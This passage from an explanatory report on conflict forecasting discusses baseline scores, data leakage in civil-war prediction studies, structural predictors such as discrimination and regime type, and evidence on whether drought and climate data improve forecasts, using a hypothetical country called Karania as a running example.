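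Because the CRPS is measured in deaths, large wars dominate the average. A forecast of 9,000 for a month with 10,000 deaths adds 1,000 to the total, 25 times as much as missing Karania's November. If the forecast is zero everywhere, nine of the ten country-months with the largest errors between 2018 and 2023 are in Ethiopia or Ukraine. Hegre and colleagues warn in the 2024 preprint of the challenge paper that CRPS values from different test periods cannot be compared, because the scale changes with the amount of violence.

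### The baselines

To see what the entrants had to beat, the organisers scored several simple rules on the years 2018 to 2023, using only data up to October of the year before:

- All zeros: nobody dies anywhere.
- Last value: October's death count repeats in every month of the next year, with a narrow spread around it.
- Past 12 months: each of the place's last 12 monthly counts is equally likely. The team nicknamed this "conflictology". Another version for cells adds the counts from neighbouring cells.
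- Global draw: random values from all countries over the past 20 years, so every place gets practically the same forecast.

The table gives the average CRPS.

| Baseline | Countries, 2018–2022 | Countries, 2023 | Countries, 2018–2023 | Cells, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 57.50 | 53.54 | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last value | 54.00 | 678.96 | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Past 12 months | 49.16 | 50.36 | 49.36 | 0.51 |
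| Past 12 months, with neighbours | – | – | – | 0.45 |
| Global draw | 56.87 | 52.72 | 56.17 | 0.45 |

A forecast of all zeros scores the average number of deaths per country-month. Repeating the last value did slightly better than that up to 2022, but much worse in 2023, when the forecast for every month was the death toll of October 2022. Its country-level score for 2023, 678.96, multiplied by roughly 190 countries, gives a total error of about 130,000 deaths a month. Its cell-level score, 9.75 across some 13,000 cells in Africa and the Middle East, gives nearly the same total, so almost all of the error came from those regions and not from Ukraine. The main source was probably Ethiopia, where the government and the Tigrayan forces signed a truce on 2 November 2022, just after the month that the baseline kept repeating.

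The 12-month baseline also included October 2022, but only as one possibility in twelve. If a forecast gives a huge toll a one-twelfth probability and nobody dies, the CRPS is that toll multiplied by one-twelfth squared, or 1/144. An error of 130,000 deaths therefore counts as about 900.

At the end of December, the 12-month rule's forecast for Karania consists of nine zeros and the values 3, 7 and 40. If January is peaceful, it scores 0.53, while repeating December's seven deaths scores 7. If 40 people die in January, the rule scores 32.2 and repeating December scores 33. At the end of August, after five years of peace, the rule's forecast was twelve zeros. The rule is the strongest baseline for countries on average, but it cannot predict an outbreak in a peaceful country. A model could beat it just by tracking existing wars more closely, so judging outbreak forecasts requires a separate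 score for places that have been at peace.

The global draw uses no information about individual countries, yet it beat all zeros in all six years, always by less than one point. In 2022 it was the best of the four country baselines. Forecasting a small chance of deaths everywhere raises the score only a little where peace holds and lowers it a little where war breaks out. Beating all zeros by a point is therefore no evidence that a model can tell one country from another.

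For cells, three baselines tie at 0.45. The other two scores favour the version with neighbours, which has an ignorance score of 0.09 against 0.11 for all zeros, and an interval score of 8.61 against 8.98. Differences this small make it hard to show progress on a fine map, especially because a forecaster gets no credit for placing a battle one cell away from where it happened.

### Data leakage

A score is misleading if the model had information during the test that it would not have in a real forecast, a problem called *data leakage*. Researchers therefore fit a model to one set of years and score it on later ones. For the 2019 evaluation, the VIEWS team trained its models on data from 1990 to 2011, used 2012 to 2014 to adjust the probabilities, and tested on 2015 to 2017. Leakage can still occur through the data used to make a prediction. Suppose a modeller tries to predict Karania's September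 outbreak using the number of refugees who left the country that year. The model would appear accurate, but most of those people fled because of the fighting it was supposed to predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked for leakage in the 12 papers they found on predicting civil war that tested predictions on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Four had errors due to leakage. Those four were also the only ones that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability.

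An earlier draft, Kapoor and Narayanan's *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), traces each error. David Muchlinski and co-authors reported in 2016 that random forests, which average many decision trees, were far better than logistic regression. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. They filled the gaps with a statistical procedure that worked on the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether war broke out. The procedure therefore tended to give countries that went to war values typical of war in the training data.

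Two papers, one by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood and one by Yu Wang, reused a dataset from the first paper in which missing values had been filled in. Wang had set out to correct other mistakes in Muchlinski's work. The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and co-authors, used records of civil war from other datasets as predictors.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In Wang's paper, the complex models' lead in ROC area shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. On Kaufman's data, no model beat a baseline that predicted the same outcome as the year before. The corrected results for Wang and Kaufman may still overstate accuracy, because both had shuffled the years before splitting the data, so a model could learn from 1990 to "predict" 1970. Kapoor and Narayanan kept that design in their main comparison so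 that the old and new results would cover the same wars.

*How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, a separate re-analysis, found another fault in Muchlinski's paper. Cross-validation means holding out each part of the data in turn and testing the model on it. Muchlinski's team used one round of it both to choose the model's settings and to estimate its error. The chosen settings did best partly because of luck on the held-out parts, so the error estimate is too low.

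Kapoor and Narayanan found all four errors by reading the code and could not have found any of them from the text of the papers alone. Three more papers met their other criteria but came without complete code and data, so nobody could check them in the same way. Leakage is also common outside political science. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

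Comparisons between models are also uncertain when the test data contain few conflicts, but nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis, for instance, reported that their model had a better ROC area than its four rivals, but their test data contained only 11 civil war onsets. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for the model's area of 0.85, and the model's lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance.

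Twelve papers are a small sample, and the four faulty ones relied heavily on slowly changing national data, so they do not show that complex models are useless for monthly forecasts of deaths. They do show why a forecast published before the event is stronger evidence than a retrospective test. In the 2023/24 challenge, teams submitted forecasts in June 2024 for July 2024 to June 2025. The tests on 2018 to 2023 were easier in at least one way, because teams had UCDP's final figures for months when a forecaster at the time would have had only provisional ones. But a single year contains few outbreaks, and one war can largely determine the scores, as happened with the last-value baseline in 2023. The organisers therefore planned to give the six past years and the true future about equal weight.

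## Do exclusion, poverty and political institutions help predict war?

Researchers cannot use recent violence to tell which of the many countries at peace is most likely to go to war, so they turned to *structural factors*, which are slowly changing conditions such as income, political exclusion and regime type. Statistical studies have linked these conditions to civil war for decades, but whether they improve a forecast depends on how far ahead it is made.

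### How slow conditions could lead to war

Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) argue in *Square Pegs in Round Holes* that political exclusion can lead to war in several steps. Rulers keep offices and public money for their own ethnic group. Members of the excluded groups compare themselves with those in power, see the difference as unjust and blame the government. Their shared identity makes it easier for leaders to organise them and for individuals to accept the risks of fighting. If the leaders also have money and weapons, some of these groups rebel.

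Other scholars doubt that grievances explain much. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that frustration is too common to account for something as rare as rebellion. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin controlled for income per head and found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more prone to civil violence than others. Buhaug and colleagues reply that diversity is the wrong thing to measure, because a diverse country can share power among its groups.

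The usual index of diversity, ethnic fractionalisation, is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. The Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min helped create, instead records each politically relevant group's access to state power in every year since 1946. Its scale has seven steps, from a monopoly of power down to active discrimination. Buhaug and colleagues divide the size of the largest group that faces discrimination by the combined size of that group and the groups in power.

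Suppose that Karania has a ruling group of 12 million people, 4 million northerners who face discrimination, and a third group of 4 million that has no share of power but faces no active discrimination. Fractionalisation is 0.56, and the discrimination index is 4 / (4 + 12), or 0.25. If the government brings northerners into the cabinet, the discrimination index drops to zero and fractionalisation stays at 0.56. To measure economic inequality between groups, the researchers laid a map of economic output over a map of where each group lives, then divided national income per head by that of the poorest group. The output map covers only 1990, so this index does not change over time.

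Poverty may make war more likely in two ways. Bleaney and Dimico argue that people who can earn little in peacetime give up less by joining a rebellion, so rebels can recruit them cheaply. A poor state also has less money for soldiers and police. Researchers usually measure poverty by income per head or by infant mortality, which also reflects how well a government provides basic services. Neither measure can separate the two effects, but a forecaster doesn't need to know which matters more.

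Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) argue in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* that political institutions matter because a united government can usually defeat rebels, while a divided one may be unable to act. They expect the greatest danger where elections are competitive but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their data come from Polity, which scores countries on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Because the middle of the scale mixes very different regimes, they sorted countries into types using two of its components, how openly a country chooses its leader and how freely people can compete in politics. The main alternative to Polity is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), which draws its scores from surveys of country experts.

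### Why a real cause can predict little

Statistical significance measures how surprising a pattern would be if the condition being studied made no difference. Suppose a condition triples the yearly risk of civil war, from 0.5% to 1.5%. In 10,000 country-years, half of them with the condition, researchers would expect 75 onsets where it is present and 25 where it is absent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times, so the condition is highly significant. But if a forecaster warned of war wherever the condition was present, 98.5% of the warnings would be wrong, and a quarter of the wars would still be missed. More data would make the researchers more certain of the gap but would not widen it.

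Buhaug and colleagues estimate that the yearly risk of an ethnic war over control of the government rises from under 0.3% to 1.3% when their index of ethnic discrimination goes from very low to very high.

Michael Ward, Brian Greenhill and Kristin Bakke drew attention to this problem in a 2010 article on "policy by p-value". They took two influential models of civil war, one by Fearon and Laitin and one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, and removed the variables one at a time to see how much worse each model predicted. Removing some of the statistically significant variables made hardly any difference. The full models also predicted poorly. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Blair and Sambanis (2020) describe the forecasts from Fearon and Laitin's theory as surprisingly inaccurate and those from Collier and Hoeffler's as not much better.

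In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) later used Fearon and Laitin's model, with data ending in 1999, to forecast 2000 to 2009, when 33 civil wars began. At a probability threshold of 50%, the model predicted two of them and gave no false alarms. At 10%, it predicted 15 and gave 256 false alarms, so about 95% of the warnings were wrong.

Part of that failure comes from the design of the test. Each country's probability builds up until a war breaks out, so Nigeria's rises from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. The 54% is the chance of a war at some point in those five years, but the researchers scored it as a forecast for 2004 alone. In 2000, before the probabilities had built up, the model implied two onsets and there were three. But its ROC area for that year was 0.35, meaning it ranked the countries worse than random guessing would, though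 three onsets are very few to judge by.

The ROC area over the whole decade was 0.65. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, got 0.74 for the same model by splitting the data at random. A random split puts some years of a country's history in the training data and adjacent years in the test data, which especially inflates the measured predictive power of variables that hardly change.

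Slow variables differ a lot between countries but change very little from year to year. The extreme example in *The right kind of variance* (2014), a post on the forecasters' blog Predictive Heuristics, is the share of a country covered by mountains. It may help explain why one country has had more rebellions than another, but it is the same in the year before a war as in the ten years before that. The post adds that monthly figures for national income would not help much either, because income would still change gradually.

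An average effect may also be a poor guide to any one country. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, recommend that researchers calculate the effect for every country in the data, so that readers can see how many are close to the average.

### The Task Force model

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force chose its variables by how well they predicted the onset of instability, which it defined more broadly than war. The definition covered civil wars that caused at least 1,000 deaths in total and 100 a year. It also covered genocides and "adverse regime changes", such as the collapse of a state or a sharp move from democracy towards autocracy.

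Goldstone and colleagues studied 117 onsets of instability between 1955 and 2003. For each one, they randomly picked three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same time, and compared conditions in all four countries two years before the onset. They tested many variables from the literature and dropped those that did not help to separate the unstable countries from the stable ones, even if they were statistically significant. The dropped variables included inequality, oil exports, ethnic diversity and income per head. They kept four: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority.

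Regime type was the strongest of the four predictors. The table shows the odds of an onset relative to a full autocracy, with the other three variables held constant.

| Regime type | Examples given | Odds of civil war | Odds of adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | North Korea, Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | Singapore, Jordan | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | Albania | 2.7 | 13.2 |
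| Partial democracy with factionalism | Venezuela in the early 2000s | 28.5 | 157 |
| Full democracy | Costa Rica, Mongolia | 1.7 | 3.5 |

These estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 28.5 estimate runs from about 7 to 118, and the civil war figures for full democracies and for partial democracies without factionalism are statistically indistinguishable from 1. The last column also partly reflects definitions, because a full autocracy has little democracy to lose. Discrimination roughly tripled the odds of civil war but had no clear effect on regime change, which fits the argument about exclusion.

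The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, when they label a country factional. A model that uses the label may therefore be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest and protest to the model, and the effect of regime type hardly changed. That answers most of the objection for forecasting, since forecasters can use early violence as a warning sign. But hindsight could still bias the coding. A coder who scores 1996 after a war has broken out in 1998 may be quicker to see factions in 1996, and no forecaster at the time would have known about the war.

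The model correctly classified about 80% of the onsets and 80% of the stable cases. But the researchers had made onsets a quarter of their sample, a much larger share than in reality, and even there only about 60% of the model's warnings were right. For a more realistic test, they ranked all eligible countries in each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weights. Of the 21 onsets in those years, 18 happened in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before. But that fifth also included 233 country-years without an onset, so only 7% of the warnings were right.

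The 7% risk in the riskiest fifth is still far above the average of 1.7% a year and the 0.3% outside that fifth. However, nine of the 21 onsets were changes of regime with no civil war, such as Zambia's in 1996, so the test is weaker evidence about predicting war than the total suggests. The test was also not fully out-of-sample, because the researchers chose the four variables using data up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model put three of the four later onsets in the riskiest fifth.

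The Task Force also compared its model with Fearon and Laitin's variables on the same matched sample. For civil wars alone, the Task Force model missed on average 12 of about 64 onsets and gave 37 false alarms, while Fearon and Laitin's variables missed 19 and gave 56. Neural networks, a more complicated method, did not do substantially better than the four-variable model.

### Inequality between groups or between individuals

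The Task Force found that inequality between individuals, the kind usually tested, did not help its predictions. Buhaug and colleagues asked whether inequality between ethnic groups would predict better. They fitted two models to data from 1960 to 1999, both including income, population, democracy and whether the country had been at war the year before. One added ethnic fractionalisation and the Gini coefficient, the standard index of income inequality between individuals. The other added discrimination, income gaps between groups, and indicators for power-sharing and for groups that had recently lost status.

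The researchers then used conditions in 1999 to forecast whether each of 130 countries would have a new civil war between 2000 and 2009, using UCDP's lower threshold of 25 deaths a year. They converted each country's yearly probability *p* into a ten-year one with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a yearly risk of 6.7% becomes 50% over the decade. Wars broke out in 26 countries. At a probability threshold of 50%, the model with group inequality correctly forecast eight of them and gave nine false alarms, while the model with individual inequality correctly forecast four and gave ten. Their ROC areas were 0.76 and 0.73, respectively.

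The group measures therefore predicted better, but a difference of four wars could easily be luck. Even the better model missed 18 of the 26. The 26 include the United States, because UCDP counted the attacks of September 2001 as an armed conflict over its government.

The statistical evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence from the forecasting test. Discrimination against a large group raised the risk of ethnic wars over the government but not of separatist ones, while a very poor group raised the risk of separatist wars. Both results held when the researchers used a list of larger wars, with at least 1,000 deaths. Ethnic fractionalisation, which had looked important for smaller conflicts, no longer had a clear effect on the larger wars taken together.

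### Adding events to slow conditions

The grievance model can identify Karania as risky, but its forecasts for May and September would be almost the same. Chiba and Gleditsch (2017), in *The shape of things to come*, tried to fix this by moving to monthly data and adding event counts from ICEWS, the machine-coded news dataset. They counted what governments did to rebels, opposition parties and civilians separately from what rebels and opposition parties did to governments, and counted words separately from deeds. They reasoned that attacks on the government should be the best sign of a coming war. The number of recorded events had risen steeply since 1996, although most scholars think violence had fallen, so they let the weight of each count change over time.

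Event data improved the forecasts modestly, but not in every test. Models with grievance measures did better than models that used only events, even though the forecasts were for single months.

Blair and Sambanis came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They also used ICEWS, but instead of broad totals they used the kinds of events that theories of escalation treat as steps toward civil war. Their model forecast onsets one month and six months ahead, with ROC areas of 0.82 and 0.85. They reported that it beat models built from countries' structural characteristics and models that used events not chosen by theory. They concluded that, over short periods, information on how a conflict is escalating can replace information on structural conditions.

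Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021) redid the analysis in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* and reported that several of the models without a theory beat the escalation model. They found that Blair and Sambanis had set up two of the structural alternatives incorrectly. For the first half of 2016, Blair and Sambanis had also scored their forecasts against ongoing wars instead of new ones, which are much harder to predict. The main criticism was that they had used a smooth ROC curve generated by a formula. Drawn directly from the data, the curve is a staircase that goes up one step for each onset. According to Beger and colleagues, the escalation model came out ahead only with the smooth version.

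Blair and Sambanis (2021) called this claim false in their reply, *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction*. They described the other criticisms as misguided or inconsequential and the choice between smooth and stepped curves as a minor technical matter. After further analysis, they wrote that their model did as well as the alternatives or better. This was more modest than their 2020 claim that it consistently beat the alternatives, sometimes dramatically.

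With only 11 onsets in the test data, the choice of curve can change the ranking of models with similar scores. If the ranking depends on that choice, the test is too small to show which model is better. The faults in the structural models matter more for judging whether slow-changing conditions help predict war. If Beger and colleagues are right about those faults, the 2020 comparison is not good evidence that event data can replace data on structural conditions.

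### One month, one year, ten years

For a country already at war, structural factors add very little to a forecast for next month, because last month's deaths are a much better predictor. Structural factors are more useful for ranking countries at peace by risk, as Chiba and Gleditsch's monthly tests suggest, but they cannot identify the month in which war will start. If a country has a yearly risk of 6%, its average monthly risk is about 0.5%, and its infant mortality and regime type would not show which month is riskiest. Tikuisis and colleagues (2012) combined structural factors with event data to forecast half-month periods and usually got more than 90% of them right. But conflict occurred in only about 6% of the periods, so forecasting peace every time would have been about as accurate. The researchers judged precision and recall too low for practical use.

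Structural factors can produce a useful shortlist of peaceful countries at risk in the next year or two, like the Task Force's riskiest fifth, though most countries on it will stay stable. It is less clear how much these factors add to a detailed record of past violence. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction* describes a test on local data from Colombia and Indonesia, with two decades of violence records and hundreds of yearly risk factors. Detailed histories of violence gave the best forecasts a year ahead. Social and economic data alone did nearly as well, which suggests that the two contain much of the same information. Neither could predict new outbreaks or escalations well.

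Past violence may matter less for countries that have been at peace for some time. Goldstone and colleagues found no evidence that earlier instability raised the risk of a new onset. However, they treated episodes less than five years apart as a single episode, so a relapse after two years of peace did not count as a new onset. Their result applies only to countries that have already got through the years in which relapse is most likely, so it does not necessarily contradict the conflict trap.

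Structural factors are most useful over several years, because the conditions they describe will probably last. When Goldstone and colleagues used data from four years before an onset instead of two, accuracy fell only to 75%. They estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. In the forecasts for 1995 to 2004, the riskiest tenth had 14 onsets in about 125 country-years, or 11% a year. For a country that stays in that group, this implies a 45% chance of an onset over five years and 70% over ten, consistent with the estimate. These figures include regime changes without a war, and none of the cross-country tests covers the wars that began after 2016, such as those in Tigray and Sudan.

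## Do drought, water shortage and food prices help predict conflict?

Unlike infant mortality or regime type, rainfall changes every season, and satellites measure it even in districts that reporters rarely visit. If drought leads to violence, weather data could help predict when a war will start.

### How a dry season could lead to violence

Suppose the rains fail in Karania's northern province, where most families farm. The poor harvest lowers incomes, so the rebels can recruit young farmers more cheaply. Harari and La Ferrara (2017) tested for such effects in African grid cells, and described the income channel as hypothesised but not yet proven. They measured weather during the growing season, not the whole year, because a dry spell after the harvest has little effect on farm income.

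A poor harvest can also push up food prices. Higher prices hurt people who buy their food but can help farmers who still have grain to sell, so the same price rise may have opposite effects in a city and in the surrounding countryside. Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) note in *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* that banning food exports after a crop failure may cause instability in other countries.

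Drought can also bring herders into conflict with farmers. *Providing context to conflict in the Lake Chad Basin* (Sogno, Hoeser and colleagues, 2026) describes herders who find poor grazing at their usual stops and move on to places with reliable water. Some cross land that is closed to them, and others arrive before the harvest is in, so their cattle damage the crops. Community leaders traditionally settled such disputes, but in many places the old institutions have gone and nothing effective has replaced them. Violence can also displace herders and lead to similar clashes without any drought. In 2015, hundreds of families fled attacks in Nigerian border communities and took thousands of cattle to the Diamaré plain in Cameroon, which worsened clashes between farmers and herders there.

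Scarcity sometimes reduces violence. Mach and colleagues point out that when resources are scarce, people may spend more time finding food, armed groups are harder to sustain, and communities may cooperate to share what there is.

Whether drought leads to fighting depends on who suffers it and how the state treats them. In *Civil conflict sensitivity to growing season drought*, von Uexkull, Croicu and colleagues (2016) studied whether ethnic groups in Africa and Asia were more likely to fight the state after a drought in their home area. Under most conditions, drought made little difference in the short term. But among groups that depended on farming, and among politically excluded groups in very poor countries, a local drought made violence more likely to continue. The researchers think that drought and conflict each make a group more vulnerable to the other. Climate Central reported that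 drought was more likely to prolong or intensify a conflict than to start one.

Drought generally has a stronger effect on riots and violence between communities than on large civil wars, according to the research review *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*. Even for riots and communal violence, drought matters only in certain settings, such as places without wells, dams or irrigation.

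### The dispute over the size of the effect

In 2013 the economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined 60 studies of climate and violence. They measured how far the climate in each place departed from its usual level, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the climate there normally varies. The median estimate was a 14% rise in conflict between groups for a shift of one standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) estimated a rise of 11.3% for temperature alone.

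Halvard Buhaug and many co-authors objected in 2014 that the studies were not a representative sample of the research and that many of them overlapped, so they were not independent evidence. They also questioned whether it made sense to average the effects of different kinds of weather on different kinds of violence. When they redid the analysis, they found mixed and inconclusive results. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, replied that the critics had miscoded and misclassified studies, and that the original results held once these errors were corrected.

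Burke, Miguel, Hsiang and Joel Ferguson later updated the analysis in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024) and found average effects that were smaller but in the same direction and still highly significant. Their summary in World Commerce Review, *Climate change and conflict*, reports a rise of about 4.9% to 9.8% in group conflict, based on 80 studies.

Mach and colleagues interviewed 11 experts for six to eight hours each, then brought them together for two days. Both Burke and Buhaug were on the panel, New Security Beat reported. The experts considered only organised armed conflict within countries, whereas some earlier reviews had grouped wars with suicide and domestic violence. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%.

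The experts also ranked 16 causes of conflict, with low economic development, weak states, inequality between groups and recent violence at the top. They ranked climate low and were more uncertain about its influence than about any other factor's. On average, they estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They gave a 13% probability of a substantial increase in risk if the world warms by about 2°C, and 26% at about 4°C, assuming societies otherwise stay as they are. These are judgements by people who wrote much of the disputed research, so they are better evidence of where the two camps could agree than of how much climate affects conflict.

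*Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk* (Michelini, 2025) tested the idea that drought matters only in certain settings, using UCDP data on deaths from 1991 to 2015 and 66 social, political and geographic variables. Michelini counted a place as in drought if it was at least one standard deviation drier than usual for the time of year. He ran about 910 versions of the analysis, covering eight world regions, three types of conflict, and many sizes of map cell and time period.

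The effect of drought on deaths varied between places, and the most consistent explanation was how likely conflict already was without a drought. But the interaction between drought and existing risk was statistically significant in only 17.7% of the versions, when about 10% would be expected by chance. No other variable's interaction with drought was significant in more than 10%. The typical effect of drought on deaths rose by 0.25% for each percentage point of existing risk, so drought would add about 10% more deaths in a cell with a 40% risk of conflict than in a cell with almost no risk. That difference is smaller than UCDP's likely undercount of about 30% for an event with 100 reported deaths.

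### Tests with and without climate data

A forecaster needs to know whether climate variables improve a model's predictions on unseen data. In *Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios*, Hoch (2021) compared random forests trained with and without them. The team divided Africa into areas based on river basins and national borders, and the models predicted whether each area would have a deadly conflict event in a given year between 1995 and 2015. One version used data on past conflict, population, income, education and governance, and the other added rainfall, evaporation, flooding and soil moisture.

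| Score | Without climate data | With climate data |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Share classified correctly | 87% | 87% |

Adding the climate data either left the forecasts unchanged or made them slightly worse. Conflict in the same area a year earlier was the most important variable. However, the team held out a random 30% of the data instead of the latest years. Like the random split in Kindel's test, this favours variables that hardly change, such as income, so it may have understated how much rainfall data could improve forecasts of later years.

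In *Weather Variability and Conflict Forecasts*, researchers used a 2014 survey in Kenya to predict which kinds of conflict 1,400 people in the same places would report in 2018. Because so many Kenyans depend on farming, the researchers expected data on weather and the health of vegetation to improve a model that already had 29 social and contextual variables. Neither helped, and models with only environmental data did worst. Michelini, Šedová and colleagues (2023) reported a similar finding for the continent in *Extreme weather impacts do not improve conflict predictions in Africa*.

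Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction*, tested whether background conditions predict how large a conflict will become. They grouped ACLED events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related violence and sorted the chains into three types using 22 indicators, including temperature, rainfall and vegetation. Knowing a conflict's type either didn't help predict its size or made the prediction worse. This is weaker evidence against climate data than the title suggests, because the researchers reduced each indicator to "low", "middle" or "high" and then merged all 22 into types, which could have hidden a useful signal from rainfall.

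Other researchers find that environmental variables are important. Sogno and colleagues trained a random forest on ACLED events around Lake Chad from 2003 to 2020, and climate-related variables were among the most influential. Their importance changed with the farming calendar, which fits the account of herders and harvests. *Revisiting the Contested Role of Natural Resources in Violent Conflict Risk* also treats food and water as important predictors, partly because they appeared early and often in the model's decision trees. But a tree may use rainfall only because it separates the dry north of a region from the wet south, where conflict differs for other reasons. Importance measures therefore don't show whether the forecasts would have been worse without a variable, which requires comparing forecasts made with and without it.

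### The Water, Peace and Security tool

The Water, Peace and Security partnership built its Global Early Warning Tool for people who work on water and security. The main model, a random forest trained on deaths recorded by ACLED, forecasts whether organised violence will kill at least ten people in a province over the next 12 months. The team tested more than 80 environmental, economic and social indicators, and the current version uses 15 to 20 of them, according to WRI, one of the partners. One input is conflict over the past 12 months, according to HCSS, another partner. At launch, an area's population was the most important variable and its population density was the third most important, according to WRI's *We Predicted Where Violent Conflicts Will Occur in 2020*.

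The Water, Peace and Security team trained the model on data from January 2004 to May 2016, adjusted it on the second half of 2017 and tested it on the first half of 2018. It predicted 86% of conflicts, including more than nine in ten ongoing conflicts and six in ten "emerging" ones. Almost none of its warnings about ongoing conflicts were false alarms, but about 80% of its warnings about emerging conflicts were. WRI's *Conflict Forecast* (2024), the tool's data page, states that half of all the tool's conflict predictions are false positives.

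These figures imply that about 62 of every 100 warnings concern emerging conflicts, and that only about 12 of those come true. A province at peace that receives a warning therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of conflict. The other 38 warnings concern places already in conflict, and nearly all are right. So about three-quarters of the conflicts the tool catches were already under way, and anyone could have predicted most of them from the previous year's deaths. The team deliberately accepted this many false alarms, and compares the tool to a medical screening test that flags every worrying case for a closer look.

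The test is also short, with only six monthly forecasts. Each forecast covers 12 months, so those made in December 2017 and January 2018 share 11 months of outcomes. The data used to adjust the model therefore overlap with the data used to test it, and the six forecasts amount to little more than one independent test. The original model also worked with districts, which are smaller than the provinces it now covers.

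In WRI's *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict*, water variables were correlated with conflict but were not significant in the model's predictions. They became more significant when the researchers lowered the death threshold for conflict or looked only at emerging conflicts. This fits the evidence that drought affects small-scale violence between communities more than large wars. It also suggests that climate data are unlikely to help much in forecasting deaths from state-based conflict, as VIEWS does.

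A second model in the tool, a neural network, uses four years of monthly event counts and rainfall, along with population and farming data, to forecast the number of deadly events over the next two months. In a test from July 2021 to February 2022, its average error was 44% smaller than that of a forecast that repeated the last value. The team chose the inputs by testing the model without each one in turn, so rainfall presumably helped a little, but most of the improvement could come from the event counts.

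Water, Peace and Security does not claim that water shortages cause the conflicts it forecasts, but its quarterly reports can give that impression because analysts pick out the flagged places that have water problems. The *WPS Global Early Warning Tool August 2025 Quarterly Analysis* (2025), for example, lists Iraq's lowest water reserves in 80 years and warnings that Kabul is running out of water. Both could matter to an aid agency even if neither affected the forecast.

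### Why a real cause may add so little

Drought is common and war is rare, so warnings based on drought alone would usually be wrong. By Michelini's definition, a place is in drought about one-sixth of the time, so about 2,170 of the roughly 13,000 grid cells that VIEWS covers would be in drought in an average month. About 22 of those, or 1%, would have conflict deaths even if drought had no effect. If drought raised the risk by 10%, the number would be 24, and a forecaster who warned about every cell in drought would be right 1.1% of the time.

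Much of drought's effect on conflict may come through factors the model already measures. Mach and colleagues judged that the strongest causes of conflict, such as weak states, are not very sensitive to climate, while the most climate-sensitive causes, such as economic shocks, have less influence. If drought leads to war mainly in poor countries that exclude some groups, a model with data on poverty and exclusion already ranks those countries as high-risk. Drought data could still help predict when a war will start, but only if drought changes the risk enough to stand out from everything else that happens that month.

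Data on recent violence already capture most of the predictive information that drought data could still add. The VIEWS team includes past deaths in all of its models because they predict future deaths so well. If drought mainly prolongs existing conflicts, as von Uexkull and colleagues found, its effect is largest in places where a model already forecasts more fighting. And if a drought contributed to last month's battle, the deaths from that battle are already in the data. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which presents a model for forecasting conflict deaths, reports this pattern in eastern Congo, where drought variables received moderate weights but contributed mainly after the model had accounted for recent fighting.

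The direction of the effect can also vary by region. In Hoch's projections to 2050, climate change raises the risk of conflict in northern Africa and much of eastern Africa, but may lower it in western and northern parts of the Sahel. A model that learns one average effect for the whole continent would miss these regional differences.

Finally, forecasters can use only past weather and weather that meteorologists can predict. A failed rainy season may give a few months' notice of a poor harvest, but it is almost no help in predicting rainfall two years later. Any gain from drought data is therefore likely to be limited to forecasts less than about a year ahead, for which data on recent violence are also most useful.

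## Can news reports and other fast-changing signals warn of a first outbreak?

Rainfall, infant mortality and regime type are of little use for predicting the month in which a peaceful country will turn violent. News reports might help more, because journalists write about arrests, troop movements and failed talks before anyone dies. They also write less about other topics, such as trade, when a country's politics deteriorate. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh use both signals in the forecasts on conflictforecast.org, which they have updated every month since July 2021.

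### Why first outbreaks are the hard case

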